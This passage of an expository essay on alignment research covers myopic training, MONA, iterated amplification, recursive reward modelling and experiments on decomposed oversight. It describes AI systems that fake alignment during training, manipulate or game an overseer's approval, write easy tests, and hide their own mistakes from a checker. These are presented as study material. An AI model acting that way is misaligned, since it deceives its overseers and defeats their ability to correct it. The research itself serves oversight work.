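Shah's second answer to the complaint about cost was that the overseer could let the agent finish the episode, look at what happened, and then score each action separately. The training algorithm would still use a discount factor of zero.

Ngo replied that Shah's scheme is myopic in only one of two senses of the word. If "myopic" means that the agent doesn't work out for itself which actions led to later rewards, the scheme is myopic, because the overseer does that. If it means that an action's score doesn't depend on its observed effects, the scheme isn't myopic.

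Whether the overseer judges an action before or after seeing its results matters for the safety argument. Suppose the robot nudges the camera in the morning and earns 10 for the misleading photograph in the evening. Ordinary training without discounting credits the nudge with 10. An overseer who waits for the photograph may admire it and give both actions high approval, which also rewards the nudge. An overseer who has to judge the nudge in the morning sees no use in it and scores it at 0. Ngo concluded that anyone who values myopia because it discourages such plans can't also claim that hindsight lets myopic agents avoid most of the loss in performance.

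Shah agreed that if the worry is manipulation that takes a certain number of actions, the overseer should judge the agent before it takes that many. But he added that rewards go wrong in many other ways, which a person watching the whole episode would often catch. Ngo revised his essay to call the scheme "semi-myopia" and acknowledged that it might reduce the drawbacks of myopic training while leaving the overseer more open to manipulation.

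MONA's results support Ngo on this point. In the loan task, the exploit came back when approval depended on how a frozen model finished the job, even though training was still myopic. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a requirement beyond the discount factor, that approval must not depend on direct observation of an action's consequences. This rules out several popular automatic methods for scoring each step. The overseer can still take time to forecast consequences, since training can happen long after the agent has acted.

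Lindner gave Filan another reason to judge early. Over many steps, an agent can reach situations that people don't understand at all. There, an overseer may trust the recorded score more than their own judgement, so seeing the outcome would not help them much. This is plausible, but Liang and colleagues' experiments on shopping advice show that hindsight helps when the overseer can see the outcome clearly.

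Another participant in the 2020 discussion suggested calling training myopic only if small errors in the feedback are unlikely to cause huge errors in the results. That would make Shah's main claim true by definition. Developers would still have to find out whether a particular method met that condition, and they couldn't do so by checking the discount factor.

### Does myopic training produce myopic thinking?

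Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, since an agent may have to plan ahead to predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve of. Partway through the discussion, one participant realised that he had been defending myopic thinking while Ngo was criticising myopic training.

Evan Hubinger hopes that myopic thinking will prevent *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Such a system gives something up now for a later gain, and a system that considers only how best to answer the question in front of it has no reason to do that. Hubinger told Ngo that he cared far more about whether a system thinks myopically than about the training method, and that far-sighted training might well produce myopic thinking.

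He also rejected Ngo's assumption that the overseer has to predict the consequences of the agent's actions. The overseer could instead work out what they would do themselves, and training could reward the agent for matching that. A manipulative paragraph would then earn no reward for being persuasive, because nobody would score its effects. Hubinger wrote in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021) that a myopic agent could simulate a far-sighted process that people have good reason to think is safe. Ngo called the point about imitation reasonable, but didn't expect agents trained this way to compete with others. Another question in the discussion was what would make a system think "I will imitate someone who wants this" instead of simply wanting it.

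Even a system that cared only about the present might act as if it cared about the future. In a variant of the button example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing still earns +1 now, but it takes 10 from every agent after time step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know the time might itself be one of those later agents. If it thinks the chance of that is above 10%, it expects to lose more than 1 by pressing, so it refrains for the sake of its present reward. The essay adds that some myopic goal fits any sequence of actions, so knowing that a system is myopic can never be enough to show that it is safe. A reader of one of Hubinger's earlier essays objected that a system that cared only about the next second might still use up the world's resources in half a second if that helped it.

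Far-sighted approval might itself encourage far-sighted goals. Joe Carlsmith argues in his report *Scheming AIs* that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, which could give it a motive to fake good behaviour. His argument covers training that uses short episodes but aims to produce long-term planning, which fits a myopic agent with a far-sighted overseer. MONA's experiments don't test this argument. Lindner agreed with Filan that the MONA paper is mostly about bad behaviour that training rewards, rather than bad aims that a model has for other reasons.

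Christiano's 2014 essay suggested that Arthur, the agent, could choose his calculations as well as his actions by asking what Hugh, his overseer, would approve of. Arthur would then have no reason to look for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh wouldn't approve of the search. One reader replied that this only moves the problem of Hugh's errors from actions to calculations. The biggest question, according to Christiano's *In defense of maximization*, is how far approval can plausibly organise a system's internal behaviour. The TAMER, COACH and MONA experiments don't answer this question, because their overseers scored only what the agents did.

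## How does iterated amplification train an agent?

Iterated amplification trains a model to give on its own the answers that a person reaches with help from several copies of the model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) still lists this method among the main techniques for keeping highly capable AI systems under control.

### A person and several copies

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano and colleagues ask where a model gets its *training signal*, the labels or scores it learns from. A computer can determine who won a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But one person can't reliably judge a design for a city's transit system, and waiting to see how the system performs could take ten years.

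To compare two transit designs, a person $H$ could ask one copy of a model $X$ which design serves passengers better, another which design costs more, and a third what could go wrong. $H$ then weighs the answers, making value judgements such as how much money a shorter journey is worth. Christiano and colleagues write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for $H$ and the copies working together. $X$ learns to match this team's answers, and $H$ then works with copies of the improved $X$.

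The method assumes that the team does better than a single copy of $X$, though the team may be very inefficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, $X$ can still learn from them. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of $X$ should be easier to coordinate than people. The copies can work one after another, and they have no office politics to manage.

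The longer name for iterated amplification, used in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019), describes the method's two halves. *Amplification* answers a question slowly, using many calls to the model. *Distillation* trains the model to give the same answer in one call.

### Thirteen signs and eight rooms

One of the tasks in the 2018 paper uses a *permutation*, which is a rule for rearranging a set of items. For example, eight rooms could each have a sign pointing to a room, where no two signs point to the same one. From room 1, the signs might lead to rooms 5, 2, 7, 3, 8, 4 and 6, and then back to room 1. If $\sigma(x)$ is the room that the sign in room $x$ points to, then $\sigma^{13}(x)$ is the room you reach from $x$ by following 13 signs.

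$H$ splits a question of this kind by halving the number of signs:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

Since 13 = 6 + 6 + 1, $H$ finds $\sigma^{13}(1)$ in three steps:

| Subquestion | Source of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where do 6 signs lead from room 1? | $X$ | Room 4 |
| Where do 6 signs lead from room 4? | $X$ | Room 3 |
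| Where does the sign in room 3 point? | The map | Room 8 |

The final answer is room 8. Counting confirms this, because eight signs lead back to room 1 and five more lead to room 8.

Reading one sign is a *primitive question*, which means $H$ always gets the correct answer immediately instead of relying on $X$. $H$ can therefore follow two or three signs without $X$'s help, which gives $X$ its first reliable answers to learn from.

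### Four processes at once

Training $X$ takes far more answers than a person could produce. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, $H'$, to imitate what $H$ does. Four processes run in parallel:

1. $H$ answers sample questions with help from $X$, and the program records every subquestion, every subanswer and the final answer.
2. $H'$ learns from these records to predict which subquestions $H$ asks and what $H$ concludes from the subanswers.
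3. $H'$ takes over the role of $H$ and answers many more sample questions with help from $X$. The program stores each question with its final answer.
4. $X$ learns by supervised learning to predict the stored answer from the question.

$H'$ has much less to learn than $X$. In the room task, $H'$ has to learn to halve the number of signs, ask two subquestions, and follow one more sign if the number is odd, all without seeing the whole map. $X$ sees the map and has to produce the final room without asking subquestions, so it may find a method unrelated to halving. The program uses the halving rule only to generate training answers.

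The first two processes have to continue throughout training because $X$ keeps changing. Early on, $X$ gives mostly useless subanswers, so $H'$ can't learn from records of that stage how $H$ would use good ones. $H$ can also answer "?" when the subanswers contradict each other or don't determine an answer.

A changing $X$ can also make training unstable, because $X$ learns from answers that depend on $X$ itself. The copies that answer subquestions therefore use an average of $X$'s recent parameters over about 1,000 training batches, instead of the latest ones. Christiano and colleagues report that early experiments suggested this made training more stable.

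### From easy questions to hard ones

At first $X$ answers at random, but $H'$ soon learns to answer questions about two or three signs without $X$'s help. Once $X$ has learned to copy those answers, $H'$ can answer questions about four to seven signs by splitting each into two questions about two or three signs, which $X$ answers. After $X$ has learned these, it can help with questions about 8 to 15 signs, then 16 to 31, and finally 32 to 63.

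Evans and colleagues compare this to a recursive computer program, which would keep splitting each subquestion until it reached questions it can answer directly, so following 63 signs would take 63 look-ups. In iterated amplification, $H'$ splits the question only once, because $X$ has already learned to answer questions about 31 signs in one call. $H'$ calls $X$ twice and reads one more sign.

The sample questions have to include the subquestions that $H$ will ask. If the program chose the number of signs evenly from 2 to 63, more than half of the questions would involve at least 32 signs, and only about 3% would involve two or three. $X$ would get little practice on the questions that all the others depend on. Christiano and colleagues instead made the five ranges equally likely. Someone using the method on transit systems would have to predict what sorts of subquestions might come up,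 which could be very difficult.

Training also began with small maps of 8 rooms. The number of rooms increased towards 64, rising each time $X$ correctly predicted at least 85% of the stored answers. This gradual increase is separate from amplification, since ordinary supervised learning also needed it to learn the tasks in a reasonable time.

### How errors grow

An answer about 13 signs is normally right only if both answers about 6 signs are right. If $X$ is right with probability $p_d$ at one level of difficulty and its errors are independent, the team's accuracy at the next level is

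$$p_{d+1} = p_d^2$$

Going from two or three signs to between 32 and 63 takes four doublings. If accuracy starts at 99%, it falls to about 98%, 96%, 92% and 85% over those doublings.

This calculation assumes that $X$ copies the team perfectly. If it also makes a copying error on 1% of questions at each level, then $p_{d+1} = 0.99\,p_d^2$, and accuracy falls to about 97%, 93%, 86% and 73%.

Christiano and colleagues observed both kinds of loss in the permutation task. $X$ was always less accurate than the team it was imitating, and the team was slightly less accurate than $X$ had been on questions one level easier. These losses can shrink during training, because as $X$ improves on short routes, it also gets better training answers for long ones. If $X$ copied the team perfectly, 99% accuracy at the hardest level would require about 99.94% at the easiest.

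Copying can also remove some errors. If the team is right nine times out of ten and its mistakes are random, the right answer is still the most common one. A model that gives the most likely answer can therefore be right more often than the team. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, a follow-up using a very small model, $X$ became more reliable than its overseer, though such a small experiment yields few insights, according to the follow-up. Random mistakes are the easiest to remove this way. If $H$ always forgets the extra sign when the number is odd, $X$ will learn to forget it too.

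### Five tasks with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. A hand-written program played the part of $H$, and the number of calls to it shows how much expert help the method needed:

| Task | Question | How $H$ splits it | Calls to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of two others? | Find the value of each of the two, then look up the result | 6,000 |
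| Permutation powering | Where do $k$ steps lead? | Take half the steps twice | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask about that point | 20,000 |
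| Shortest path | How far is it from $x$ to $y$ along one-way links? | Find the first point on the route, ask how far it is from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

Measured in training steps, the amplified models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as the same kind of model trained by supervised learning on correct answers. Supervised learning required tens of millions of labelled examples, whereas amplification required 6,000 to 24,000 calls to $H$.

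This reduces the need for expert help, but not for computation. $H'$ and the copies of $X$ produced the huge number of answers that $X$ learned from. Each answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both models, and $X$ then trained on it about ten times. Generating the answers therefore took about as much computation as learning from them, which roughly doubled the total per question. Generating them on a separate machine during training avoided a longer wait.

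The shortest-path task shows that a subquestion need not be easier than the original question. To find the first point on the route from $x$ to $y$, the program asks $X$ the same question. It then gets another candidate, either by asking again or by choosing a random neighbour of $x$, and keeps whichever is closer to $y$ according to $X$. An early answer may be little better than a guess, but comparing it with an alternative can improve it slightly, and $X$ then learns the improved answer. Policy iteration makes progress in a similar way.

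### What the experiments left out

Christiano and colleagues say that a hand-written $H$ does not show whether people can split up interesting real questions. A rule for halving the number of signs is easy to write, but there is no obvious rule for comparing two transit systems. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, explains that involving a real person would have introduced complications and that the researchers planned to do it later.

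$X$ also learned by imitation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version *imitative amplification*. Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications would instead train $X$ by reinforcement learning, with the team's judgements as the reward, but they did not try this.

All five tasks had known answers, so the researchers could measure the accuracy of $X$ and knew that the tasks were learnable, since the same kind of model could master them from correct answers. The method is meant for tasks where nobody can measure accuracy, and Evans and colleagues warn that a task may not be learnable. For example, a small neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in a single call, even from correct answers. A person could split 8 × 17 into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7, and split larger products in the same way, but the network couldn't learn to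 do all those steps in one call.

Evans and colleagues also note that each task had its own freshly trained model and that each question split into smaller questions of the same kind. The question about transit designs would instead split into questions about construction costs, interest rates, travel habits and landscape, and a single $X$ would have to learn to answer all of them.

### Expert iteration and dynamic programming

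Iterated amplification closely resembles *expert iteration*, a method for learning board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) tested this method on the board game Hex. The "expert" is a search program that plays thousands of simulated games before each move. The "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to predict the expert's choice without searching. The expert then uses the apprentice's suggestions to decide which moves to explore, so it finds better moves for the apprentice to learn.

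Anthony and colleagues showed that both halves of this cycle can work. An apprentice trained on moves from a search of 10,000 simulated games won 87 of 162 games against the same search. When the search used the apprentice's suggestions, it won 97% of its games against the unaided version. Doubling the number of simulated games instead gave a win rate of only 56%. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by a similar method.

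Christiano and colleagues describe both methods as analogues of *dynamic programming*, which solves small problems first, stores the answers in a table and uses them to solve larger ones. In the room task, a program could work out where three signs lead from every room, use that table to find where six signs lead, and do the same for 13. But the table would work for only one map, and there are about $10^{89}$ ways to arrange the signs in 64 rooms. A neural network replaces the table because it can learn a procedure that works for maps it was not trained on.

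The equation for $Q^*$, which adds the present reward to the value of the next state, is also a form of dynamic programming. It builds the value of an action from a value the program has already estimated, just as $H'$ builds an answer about 13 signs from answers about six. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as an approximate form of policy iteration in which the search improves the policy by looking several moves ahead instead of one.

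Unlike expert iteration and dynamic programming, iterated amplification has no external objective. Every simulated game of Hex ends with a winner, and a dynamic program for finding the best actions starts with known rewards. In iterated amplification, what counts as a good answer depends only on how $H$ splits questions and combines the answers. OpenAI therefore describes expert iteration as strengthening an existing training signal and iterated amplification as building one from scratch.

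The method can be applied to questions that have no score because it doesn't need an external objective, but this also makes its training less likely to be stable. In the discussion of Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019), a reader pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players choose their moves at random. The outcome gives AlphaGo Zero information that $X$ doesn't have. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said that this was part of the motivation for the experiments.

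Another reader suggested that $X$ has some grounding too, because the chain of subquestions ends in ones that $H$ answers without help. In the room task, $H$ reads these answers directly from the signs, so a correct rule for combining them leads to the right room. In the transit example, $H$ also has to decide how much a passenger's time is worth. If $H$ sets that value too low, $X$ will learn to favour cheap, slow designs, and training will not correct this.

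## Can myopic agents serve as the components of amplification?

Myopic agents fit easily into iterated amplification, because the method already trains the model $X$ on one answer at a time. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) trained a language model this way to summarise whole novels. The main drawback is that a subanswer can ruin the final answer and still get a high score, because its score doesn't depend on the final answer.

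### Three ways to score an answer

When the person $H$ compares two transit designs, one subquestion might be "How much would a tram line cost?" In training, this question is its own episode, which ends once $X$ answers and gets a score. How $H$ later uses the answer doesn't affect the score.

The score can come from:

- imitation, where $H$ and several copies of $X$ answer the same question and $X$ learns to give their answer
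- approval, where $H$ and the copies read $X$'s answer and rate it
- a reward model, which learns to predict those ratings and then rates most of the answers itself

Let $q$ be the question, $a^*$ the answer that $H$ and the copies reach, and $S(q,a)$ their rating of an answer $a$. If $\hat{S}$ is the reward model's prediction of that rating, $X$ learns to maximise one of these:

$$\text{imitation:}\ \log p_X(a^*|q) \qquad \text{approval:}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim X}[S(q,a)] \qquad \text{reward model:}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim X}[\hat{S}(q,a)]$$

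Imitation is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, but it is just as short-sighted because none of these objectives includes the score for another question. Training is still far-sighted within an answer, as it is for chatbots trained on single replies, because one score covers all the answer's tokens.

Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modelling*, which they describe as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. The user first trains an agent $A_1$ on their feedback. $A_1$ then helps the user evaluate the work of a second agent, $A_2$, which helps evaluate a third, and so on. If $A_2$ writes a fantasy novel, for example, $A_1$ might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop.

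The novel-writing agent could be an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that writes for weeks and gets its reward at the end. Recursive reward modelling therefore doesn't require myopic agents, whereas the imitation and approval versions use one-step training by design.

### Approval-based amplification

Evan Hubinger describes the approval version in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He suggests training $X$ with an algorithm such as Deep TAMER or Deep COACH. One round of training might go like this:

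1. $X$ answers the question "Should the city build a tram line or bus lanes?" by recommending the tram and giving its reasons.
2. $H$ asks copies of $X$ about this answer, for example whether the cost estimate is realistic and what the answer leaves out.
3. $H$ considers their replies and rates the answer 0.7 out of 1.
4. The algorithm uses the rating to adjust how likely $X$ is to give such an answer, and the episode ends.
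5. Copies of the updated $X$ help $H$ to rate the next answers.

To keep the training fully myopic, a developer using Deep COACH would have to switch off its eligibility trace, so that a rating doesn't also reinforce earlier answers.

Imitation and approval would lead to different systems given unlimited data, model size and training time. Imitation would produce the answers of an endless tree of people, each consulting the people below them. Researchers call this ideal HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". Only people do the reasoning in this tree, so one can assess its safety by asking what those people would do. In the approval version, people alternate with models trained to win their approval. Hubinger thinks the safety of this tree would be hard to guarantee, because any of the models might game its rating.

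Approval has the advantage of letting $X$ propose ideas $H$ would never have had. Suppose $H$ and the copies would have recommended bus lanes, but $X$ suggests running trams on a disused freight line. Imitation would give this a low score because it doesn't match the team's answer, while approval could give it a high score if $H$ sees that the idea is good. But $H$ may also give a high score to a bad idea that sounds convincing, and if its faults take years to appear, approval will seem to work better than it does.

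Hubinger mentions a way to combine the two. $H$ works out an answer before seeing $X$'s, and then rates $X$'s answer by how close it is to $H$'s own. This makes HCH the ideal again, and $X$ can't influence an answer that $H$ has already reached. But the freight line would again get a low score.

### Blank answers and dishonest checks

Hubinger argues that myopia could make agents more useful in amplification, although it is usually criticized for making them less capable. $X$ has to predict the answers that $H$ reaches with help from copies of $X$. If $X$ were optimizing for the accuracy of its later predictions, it might give $H$ simpler and less useful help now, to make $H$ easier to predict. In the extreme case, it would give blank answers.

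Suppose $X$ has an 80% chance of matching the team's answer about the cost of the tram. $H$ also relies on $X$ for ten later questions. With proper help, $H$ writes detailed answers that $X$ matches 60% of the time. With blank help, $H$ can only write "?", which $X$ matches 95% of the time. The expected number of matches is

$$\text{useful answers:}\ 0.8 + 10 \times 0.6 = 6.8 \qquad\qquad \text{blank answers:}\ 0 + 10 \times 0.95 = 9.5$$

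A model that maximised this total would therefore leave its answers blank, whereas one that counted only the present question would answer properly, because 0.8 is more than 0.

Supervised learning doesn't reward the blanks, because it treats the team's answers as fixed targets and gives $X$ no credit for making a target easy to predict. The danger comes from a model that has somehow come to care about its later scores, so the argument is about myopic thinking, which myopic training doesn't guarantee. Hubinger suggests that an overseer could check whether $X$ chooses its answers to meet a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, or for their consequences. He thinks this might be easier than looking for deception directly, though it would require good tools for examining a model's internals.

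In the approval version, one-step training also removes an incentive that ordinary training would create. Copies of $X$ help to rate $X$'s own answers, so a copy could raise the rating by hiding a mistake. Suppose the tram recommendation contains an error, and $H$ asks a copy to check it. The scores might be:

| Reply from the copy | Score for the check | Score for the recommendation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
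| Reports the error | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Says that all is well | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

One-step training teaches $X$ to report its mistakes because it scores the check by itself, whereas training on the sum would teach $X$ to hide them. MONA kept the agent from writing easy tests in the programming experiment in the same way. In both cases, the overseer has to score the honest first step at least slightly higher than the dishonest one.

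### How amplification and approval help each other

A myopic agent needs an overseer whose error in comparing two actions is smaller than the real difference between them. Amplification can reduce that error by splitting up the evaluation. Suppose the bus lanes are worth 5 points more than the tram, and an unaided person might misjudge the difference by up to 8. If $X$ helps with costs and travel times, the error might fall to 3 points, small enough for $H$ to rank the two plans correctly. $X$ then learns from better ratings and becomes a better assistant, so $H$ may later be able to rank plans that differ by only 2 points.

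One-step approval, in turn, gives amplification a training signal for questions that have no known answer. For example, $H$ can rate a cost estimate for a tram line now, without waiting for the city to build it.

Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modelling to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people who report to them, with help from other teams, so no one has to evaluate everyone's work. The arrangement depends on work being easier to evaluate than to do. That seems plausible for the fantasy novel, because most educated people could summarise its plot but few could write it.

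The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If $H$ never asks about noise, $X$ loses no points for recommending a tram that keeps half the city awake. Leike and colleagues suggest training one agent to propose how to split up the evaluation and another to point out what the proposal omits.

Errors are harder to catch when the same model does the work and helps check it. If $X$ underestimates the cost of tunnels, a copy that checks the estimate will probably make the same mistake, and $H$ will approve the result. $X$ then learns from that approval. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such mistakes would grow from one agent to the next. They suggest using several different agents, or training some specifically to look for mistakes.

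### Two right subanswers and a wrong conclusion

A set of subanswers can be misleading even when each is correct. Suppose $H$ asks two copies of $X$ about the tram. One answers that it would cost $800 million, which is true if the tram crosses the river on the existing bridge. The other answers that it would save each passenger 12 minutes, which is true if the tram gets a new bridge. Neither answer states its assumption.

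$H$ values each minute saved at $150 million and subtracts the cost. The plans then compare as follows:

| Plan | Cost ($ million) | Minutes saved | Net value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram, according to the two subanswers | 800 | 12 | +1,000 |
| Tram on the existing bridge | 800 | 4 | −200 |
| Tram on a new bridge | 1,600 | 12 | +200 |
| Bus lanes | 900 | 8 | +300 |

$H$ recommends the tram, although both real versions of it are worse than the bus lanes. An overseer who checked the cost estimate or the travel time would find good figures behind it, and $H$'s arithmetic is also right. Under imitation, $X$ would even learn the wrong recommendation, because it is trained to reproduce the team's answer.

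Suppose an engineer later spots the mistake and gives the recommendation a score of 0. If $r_i$ is the score for subanswer $i$ and $R$ the score for the recommendation, the feedback that reinforces the subanswer is

$$\text{one-step:}\ r_i \qquad\qquad \text{with credit from the final answer:}\ r_i + R$$

In one-step training, the engineer's score changes only how $X$ makes recommendations. Both subanswers keep their high scores, so $X$ will continue to leave out its assumptions. Passing the score back to the subanswers would help, but it wouldn't identify which one caused the mistake, because changing either to match the other's assumption would have prevented it.

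Some methods can prevent such mistakes without lengthening the horizon. $H$ could ask what the tram would cost "on the existing bridge", or the overseer could mark down estimates that don't state their assumptions. The overseer could also read the main question and the other subanswers before scoring each one. But all these methods require someone to foresee how a subanswer might mislead, as myopic training does elsewhere.

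Asking good subquestions is another skill that immediate scores can miss. In the 2018 experiments on amplification, a model learned to ask subquestions by copying an expert, so it needed no reward for them. If a developer wanted the model to split questions better than the expert, each subquestion would be a necessary step with no visible result of its own, like looking up a customer's order in the online shop. The overseer would have to approve of useful subquestions directly. Leike and colleagues mention the alternative of basing this feedback on real-world results, which would give up strict one-step training for that part of the system.

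### Summarising a novel from its parts

The closest real test of myopic components is the book-summary project by Wu and colleagues at OpenAI. They used versions of GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the average book in their training set had more than 100,000 words. Later models can read far more text at once, so the project now matters mainly as evidence about training on parts of a task.

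A fixed program split each book into about 200 sections. A single model summarised each section, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, to provide context for the story.

Paid raters wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries to provide training data for a reward model. Each summary was a separate episode, and no reward passed from one part of the tree to another, so the reward for a summary of chapter 3 did not depend on how it affected the summary of the book.

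Splitting the task made feedback much faster to give. A rater took more than 12 hours to read a whole book and over an hour more to summarize it, which together was over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. Raters could also trace a suspicious fact in the final summary back to the original passage.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. On average, its summaries were still much worse than the human-written ones. Raters often found that the model confused characters or listed events without conveying what the story was about.

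Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than summaries at any single step, as one would expect if errors at each level carry over to the next. For each step, raters judged the summary only against the text the model had been given. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so raters did not check the summary against the book.

Wu and colleagues give an example from a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater who saw only the same passage might well accept this. At the next level, the input contains a marriage proposal, and a summary that left it out would probably lose points for omitting something important.

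A summary of Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, which raters gave a 3, seems to show a similar failure. In it, the main character's brother Buzz dies of a heroin overdose. Later, a basketball player named Nana becomes addicted to painkillers and also dies of a heroin overdose. According to the human summary, Nana was the brother. The model seems to have turned one death into two, a mistake that is hard to notice in any one section.

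Information can be lost even when no one makes a mistake. A novel might suggest growing resentment between two characters through small details spread across twenty chapters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme is missing from the summary of the book.

The project also gives some evidence that local training improves the overall result. Further training on the lowest-level summaries generally improved ratings one level up, although Wu and colleagues did not measure this systematically. Training on just the first group of sections and the summary that combined them worked about as well as training on the whole tree.

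Training at higher levels was less successful. The last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible reason is that raters agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, which made their feedback noisier. But Wu and colleagues could not explain the drop and did not rule out a bug in the training code.

They would have preferred raters to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries to help and consulting the original text when necessary. The final summary's rating would then have measured how well it summarised the book. This would have kept the one-step training and improved the judgements. They didn't try it, partly because their models could not hold enough text.

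They also left open whether longer episodes, covering more of the tree, would work better. The experiment therefore shows that one-step training can produce a usable component, but it doesn't show how much the lack of credit between steps reduced quality. The raters' limited view could also explain many of the same errors.

### Judging one step of an argument

Wu and colleagues trained models and measured the result, so they could not easily separate errors in judgement from errors in writing. Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied how to split up difficult reasoning, ran an experiment on judgement alone. It tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell if its conclusion is true.

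The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Participants who had not read the review saw a single step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted an argument only if every step passed.

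The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 with true conclusions and 25 with false ones. Participants who saw only the conclusion did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 10 of the true conclusions and one of the false ones. So it could detect some bad arguments, but it rejected most of the good ones.

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the settings for combining the judgements after seeing the results. With other settings, the share of correct decisions was between 55% and 67%, down from 69%. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

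Requiring every step to pass makes it easy to reject a good argument. If people accept each sound step 80% of the time and their errors are independent, an argument with four sound steps passes with probability

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

To accept nine in ten good arguments of this length, they would have to accept about 97% of the sound steps. With a more lenient standard, they would accept more bad arguments.

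In one argument, the false conclusion was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that:

- the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history
- the reviewer emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism
- the film had a politically charged reception
- the reviewer was excited that it was spreading despite the ban

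These seem to support the conclusion, but none of them shows that the politics pleased the reviewer, who was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review and no short quotation expressed the problem.

In this case the judges could have noticed the gap from what they saw, but in others the missing information was elsewhere in the review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats" in the quotations but meant that they were immature adults, as details scattered through the review made clear. Ought describes such claims as more than 60% likely to be true given the quotation but less than 10% likely given the whole review, so a careful judge who sees only the quotation will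 still be wrong.

Ought examined nine false conclusions that the method accepted at one of the other settings. In eight of them, judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. Ought proposed smaller steps, better training for judges, and letting the second expert object in their own words, but had not yet tested these changes. The experiment used short reviews and inexperienced judges, and Ought did not train a model on the judgements. A model trained on them would have an incentive to produce the kind of argument that these judges wrongly accepted.

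### Finding the step that failed

If a final answer is wrong, a developer can look for the cause by hand. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes this process for a system that answers questions about science. The developer starts with a very simple way of splitting the task and compares the system's answers with reference answers. When an answer is wrong, the developer finds the subtask that failed, using a program that displays every step. The developer then splits that subtask further or changes it in some other way, and repeats the cycle.

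The developer does the credit assignment that one-step training leaves out. In the tram example, they would trace the recommendation back to the two estimates and notice that the estimates involve different bridges. But this takes skilled labour for each kind of failure. It also needs reference answers to show that something went wrong, and these may not exist for the questions amplification is meant to answer.

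Developers who build a team of cooperating language-model agents can also train every agent on the team's final result. Nobody then has to judge the separate contributions, but the signal for each agent is weak because the result also depends on chance and on the other agents. Suppose a team of ten succeeds 80% of the time when one agent gives a good subanswer and 60% of the time when it gives a bad one. The whole team must run about 40 times with each subanswer before the difference in success rates is twice its standard error, whereas a judge who can recognise the bad subanswer needs to see it only once.

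Training on the team's result also restores the agents' incentive to help each other cheat. In MONA's programming experiment, the model under ordinary training was in effect such a team. It acted as both tester and programmer, and as tester it learned to make the programmer look good.

So the better choice depends partly on how well someone can judge the parts. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated single-agent task, concentrating credit helped only when the scores identified about 80% of the necessary turns. A judge who sees only one subanswer may fall well short of that, but has a better chance when also shown the main question and the other subanswers.
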